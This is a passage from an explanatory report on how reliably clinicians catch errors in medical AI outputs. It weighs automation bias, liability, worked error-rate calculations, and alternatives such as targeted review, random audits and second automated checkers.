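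The number of AI outputs to check adds to the time pressure. According to *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day. If AI contributed to 200 of them and each check took 30 seconds, checking would take 100 minutes a day.

Price (2025), a law professor, adds in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that many clinicians lack the knowledge to catch AI errors. Price's example is a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the program had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have little chance of noticing this flaw.

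Individual clinicians similarly cannot be relied on to detect bias against a group of patients, however carefully they check, because each sees too few patients from that group. Suppose an AI is wrong for 5% of patients overall but for 10% of those in one ethnic group. A doctor who sees 40 patients from that group would see about four errors instead of two. Even if the doctor caught all four, an AI with a 5% error rate for the group would by chance produce at least that many about one time in seven. A hospital that pooled results from 4,000 such patients would find about 400 errors instead of 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

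Price expects the gap in knowledge to narrow as medical schools teach more about AI, but expects automation bias to persist. Rushed care is most common where money is short, and hospitals there also have the fewest staff to test an AI before using it. Some have no suitable reviewer. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price describes a tool that could do part of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer, the tool is of little use to patients who have no access to one.

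Adler-Milstein and colleagues argued in 2024 that clinicians' vigilance offers limited protection against AI errors. Besides complacency and automation bias, AHRQ describes two reasons vigilance might fail. People find it hard to think past a plausible answer once they have seen it, and they check an output less carefully if it agrees with what they already suspected. The agency also warns of deskilling. A radiologist who reads with AI for years may become worse at reading without it, and so worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The experiments with planted errors were far too short to detect such a decline.

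Most of these publications are arguments and contain no counts of missed errors. The experiments give these arguments considerable support, since the physicians in Biro's study missed most of the planted errors. Critics have shown that review is an unreliable last defence, but not that patients would be safer without it.

### Blame for accepting and for overriding

A clinician can spot an AI error and still let it through. In an example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, an endocrinologist judges from an ultrasound that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the doctor overrides the flag and the AI is right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

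A doctor in this position may order a biopsy that they believe is unnecessary. The doctor looked at the evidence and disagreed with the AI, so this isn't automation bias, and better training in how AI fails would not help. The hospital would have to make it safer to disagree, for instance by having a colleague quickly confirm the override.

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that physicians have to avoid both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, often without knowing how the AI reached its answer. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, their article cites research in which people consistently regarded the physician as more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator when AI contributed to a bad outcome. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" situation.

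The people blamed for an error may not be the ones a court would hold liable. US malpractice law generally compares a physician's care with that of a competent colleague in the same specialty, and it is unclear how AI changes that comparison. If most competent colleagues only glance at drafts, glancing might become the accepted standard. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that hospitals may share liability if they use untested tools, train staff inadequately or provide too little oversight, and that developers may share it if the system is flawed.

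Vague instructions make the physician's position worse. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* says manufacturers often leave it unclear whether clinicians may rely on the output or must first assess the case independently. Hardian advises AI companies, some of which would benefit from less review, but its complaint is reasonable because these are different tasks, and an independent assessment takes nearly as long as working without AI.

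The threat of blame could make clinicians check more carefully. Zhang and colleagues believe responsibility had this effect on the physicians who reviewed adherence reports. But liability doesn't give a fully booked doctor more time. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want health organisations to take on more of the burden by providing checklists, tracking outcomes to learn where the AI is reliable, and letting doctors practise on simulated cases.

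### What review still contributes

Clinicians often have information about a patient that the AI lacks. The nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert had seen the patient's dialysis catheter. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* argues that AI cannot currently replace clinicians because clinicians can interpret data, stay aware of the situation and draw on experience. Clinicians can add a missing fact without understanding the algorithm or searching its output for faults, so they may do this more reliably under time pressure than they find faults in the output, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

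Price wants hospitals and regulators to define the clinician's role more narrowly. Explaining a result kindly to a patient and double-checking its accuracy are separate jobs. A hospital that asks for both should not assume that a clinician who does the first well has also done the second.

Clinician review caught most of the clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes. The physicians who oversaw Google's g-AMIE consistently corrected made-up details, but they worsened more of its diagnoses than they improved. This evidence better supports keeping clinicians responsible for checking facts against a transcript than asking them to second-guess every diagnosis.

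AI progress strengthens the case against routinely second-guessing AI outputs. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. It also acknowledges that these tasks do not cover the full range of clinical practice. In a clinic, someone also has to gather the facts that correct reasoning depends on, such as whether the patient has stopped taking their tablets.

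A hospital that removed the reviewer would also need another way to notice when a tool starts to fail. A software update or a change in the mix of patients could suddenly raise the error rate. Clinicians who read every draft might miss most of the new errors, but they would probably report some.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how many the AI makes and what share of them the reviewers miss. If N is the number of drafts, e the share that are wrong and m the share of wrong drafts that reviewers miss, then:

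$$\text{errors that get through} = N \times e \times m$$

The table compares an AI that gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong with one that gets 25 wrong. The miss rates are illustrative and follow the pattern in the experiments on rare targets, but no study has measured how the miss rate changes as errors in drafts become rarer.

| | First AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
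| Share that reviewers miss | 40% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 7.5 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 17.5 |
| Drafts read for each error caught | 33 | 133 |

The better AI makes half as many errors, but only 12.5% fewer get through, so patients are still slightly safer. More errors would get through only if the miss rate more than doubled, to above 80%. If reviewers already miss over half of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, halving the errors cannot increase the number that get through, because the miss rate would have to exceed 100%.

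However, review becomes much less productive as the AI improves. At one minute per draft, reviewers spend 33 minutes on each error they catch with the first AI and more than two hours with the better one. Two hours of review is much easier to justify when the error is a missed blood clot than when it is a clumsy sentence.

If the hospital stopped reviewing when it bought the better AI, all 25 of its errors would get through, compared with 20 when clinicians reviewed the first AI's drafts. To match those 20 without review, the new AI would have to make 60% fewer errors than the first one, so halving the error rate would not be enough.

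The calculation so far leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce into correct drafts. If reviewers introduced an error into 1% of the better AI's 975 correct drafts, they would add almost 10 errors while removing 7.5. Few hospitals know how often their own staff introduce errors this way, although when the AI makes so few errors, this rate matters as much as the miss rate.

### Alternatives to checking every output

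A hospital could, for example, have clinicians check a few outputs thoroughly instead of checking all of them quickly. *Balancing Innovation and Control* recommends oversight in proportion to the harm an error could cause, and notes that checking every AI output is not always practical or necessary.

Suppose the hospital with the better AI picks out the riskiest 100 of its 1,000 drafts. Clinicians spend five minutes on each and miss only 20% of the errors, while the other 900 drafts go out unchecked. If the 100 drafts contain x of the 25 errors, the number that get through is:

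$$0.2x + (25 - x) = 25 - 0.8x$$

If the tenth of drafts ranked riskiest contains 15 of the 25 errors, targeted review lets 13 errors through and takes clinicians 500 minutes, while a quick check of every draft lets 17.5 through and takes 1,000 minutes. If the hospital chose the tenth at random, about 23 errors would get through. Targeted review lets fewer errors through than the quick check only if the chosen tenth contains at least 10 of them, so a hospital should measure how well its sorting works before it stops reviewing the rest. It should sort by possible harm as well as by the chance of a mistake, because a draft about chest pain may deserve a check even if it is very likely to be right.

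The MASAI breast-screening trial is the best evidence that a service can safely concentrate its effort on higher-risk cases. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial, so it supports dropping a second check on lower-risk cases but not removing the only check.

Price proposes that experts spot-check random samples of AI outputs after a product reaches the market. The hospital can then learn how often the tool is wrong, and the auditors can work slowly, away from a clinic. But the checks do not help patients whose outputs are not sampled. Auditors need to check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of outputs are wrong, assuming they recognise every error. If they miss 40% of errors, they need to check about 500.

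Sampling finds errors slowly. If 1% of an AI's drafts are wrong, auditors must check 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong draft. If the AI writes 1,000 drafts a day and auditors check 20, that takes 15 days, and by then the AI has produced about 150 wrong drafts. Sampling therefore suits tools whose errors are rarely dangerous or will be noticed later.

A second program could check every output without getting tired. Suppose it flags 60% of the better AI's 25 errors in 1,000 drafts, and 5% of the correct drafts. Clinicians would get 64 flagged drafts, 15 of them wrong. Nearly a quarter of the drafts they read would contain errors, rather than one in 40, which should make the errors easier to catch. If clinicians missed 40% of those 15, then 16 errors would get through, slightly fewer than with full review, and clinicians would have read 64 drafts instead of 1,000.

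That result depends on the second program detecting the first one's errors. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If the second program found only five of the 25 errors, about 22 would get through. There is little evidence from hospitals, and most of the flags that researchers checked by hand in the Scout study were false alarms.

AI can also act alone on a narrow task. Hardian describes a product from its client Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays and removes them from radiologists' lists, while a person regularly audits a sample. The product is certified in Europe as a medical device. Hardian does not say how many abnormal X-rays the product wrongly reports as normal, which a hospital would need to know.

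Price urges the FDA and professional bodies to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, because good results from an AI and a specialist working together do not show how the AI would perform in a clinic without a specialist. The fair comparison is with the care patients would otherwise get, which for some is a busy radiologist and for others is a long wait.

Lawmakers could also require developers to show how many planted errors typical users catch at a realistic pace, and hospitals to state how many outputs each reviewer handles and in how much time. The available advice is less concrete. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and set procedures for overriding the AI. In Xu's skin experiment, explanations made members of the public more likely to follow wrong AI advice, so a dashboard could satisfy an inspector without helping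 reviewers catch errors.

| Alternative | What it demands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of high-risk cases only | A reliable way to rank cases, and time for thorough checks | A large trial in breast screening, where one radiologist still read every scan |
| Random sampling | Expert auditors, and errors that can wait | Proposals, with well-understood statistics |
| Second automated check | A checker that makes different mistakes from the first AI | Early and mixed |
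| AI alone, with an audit | Proof of accuracy without a clinician, and a narrow task | A certified product in use, described by a consultancy with an interest in it |
| Duties on developers and hospitals | Standards that a regulator can measure and enforce | Proposals, with no direct test of whether they reduce missed errors |

These options work better together. A hospital that reviews only high-risk drafts also needs to review a random sample of the others to find out whether its sorting has failed. Price's concern about smaller hospitals applies to all of these options, since each requires expertise that a rural clinic may not have. National bodies or large health systems would probably have to do much of the testing for such clinics.

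### When review is realistic

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen propose four conditions for meaningful oversight, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. Reviewers must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. These conditions are more demanding than the wording of the EU's rules, which does not mention time.

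Meeting all four conditions might not be enough, because the Australian students had a warning, a drug reference, the freedom to override the alerts and no countdown, and still did badly. This is a good reason to measure how many errors reviewers catch instead of inferring it from their working conditions.

Relying on clinicians to catch AI errors is most realistic if they can quickly compare the output with evidence that does not come from the AI, such as a transcript or a laboratory result. Overriding the AI should take little more effort than accepting it and carry no extra blame. The hospital should also have tested its reviewers with planted errors in simulated cases that match the pace and interruptions of an ordinary day.

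The number of outputs must also fit the time available for review. A doctor with 30 protected minutes can check 20 outputs for 90 seconds each. If the AI produces 60, the hospital can provide another hour, generate fewer outputs or decide which 40 will go without a proper check. If it does none of these, the doctor will decide alone which outputs to check properly, probably without recording the decision.

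By these standards, the rural doctor described at the start could reasonably check the antibiotic warning, which involves one drug combination and one clotting test. The doctor could also realistically check the clinical note for false statements if they did it straight after the visit, though omissions would still be hard to catch. Reviewing the six draft replies is manageable if the doctor sets aside a few minutes, but much less so between patients. The X-ray is the hardest case because the doctor is not a radiologist and may be unable to tell when the program is wrong. A radiologist elsewhere would have to read it, or the hospital would have to rely on the program's accuracy alone.
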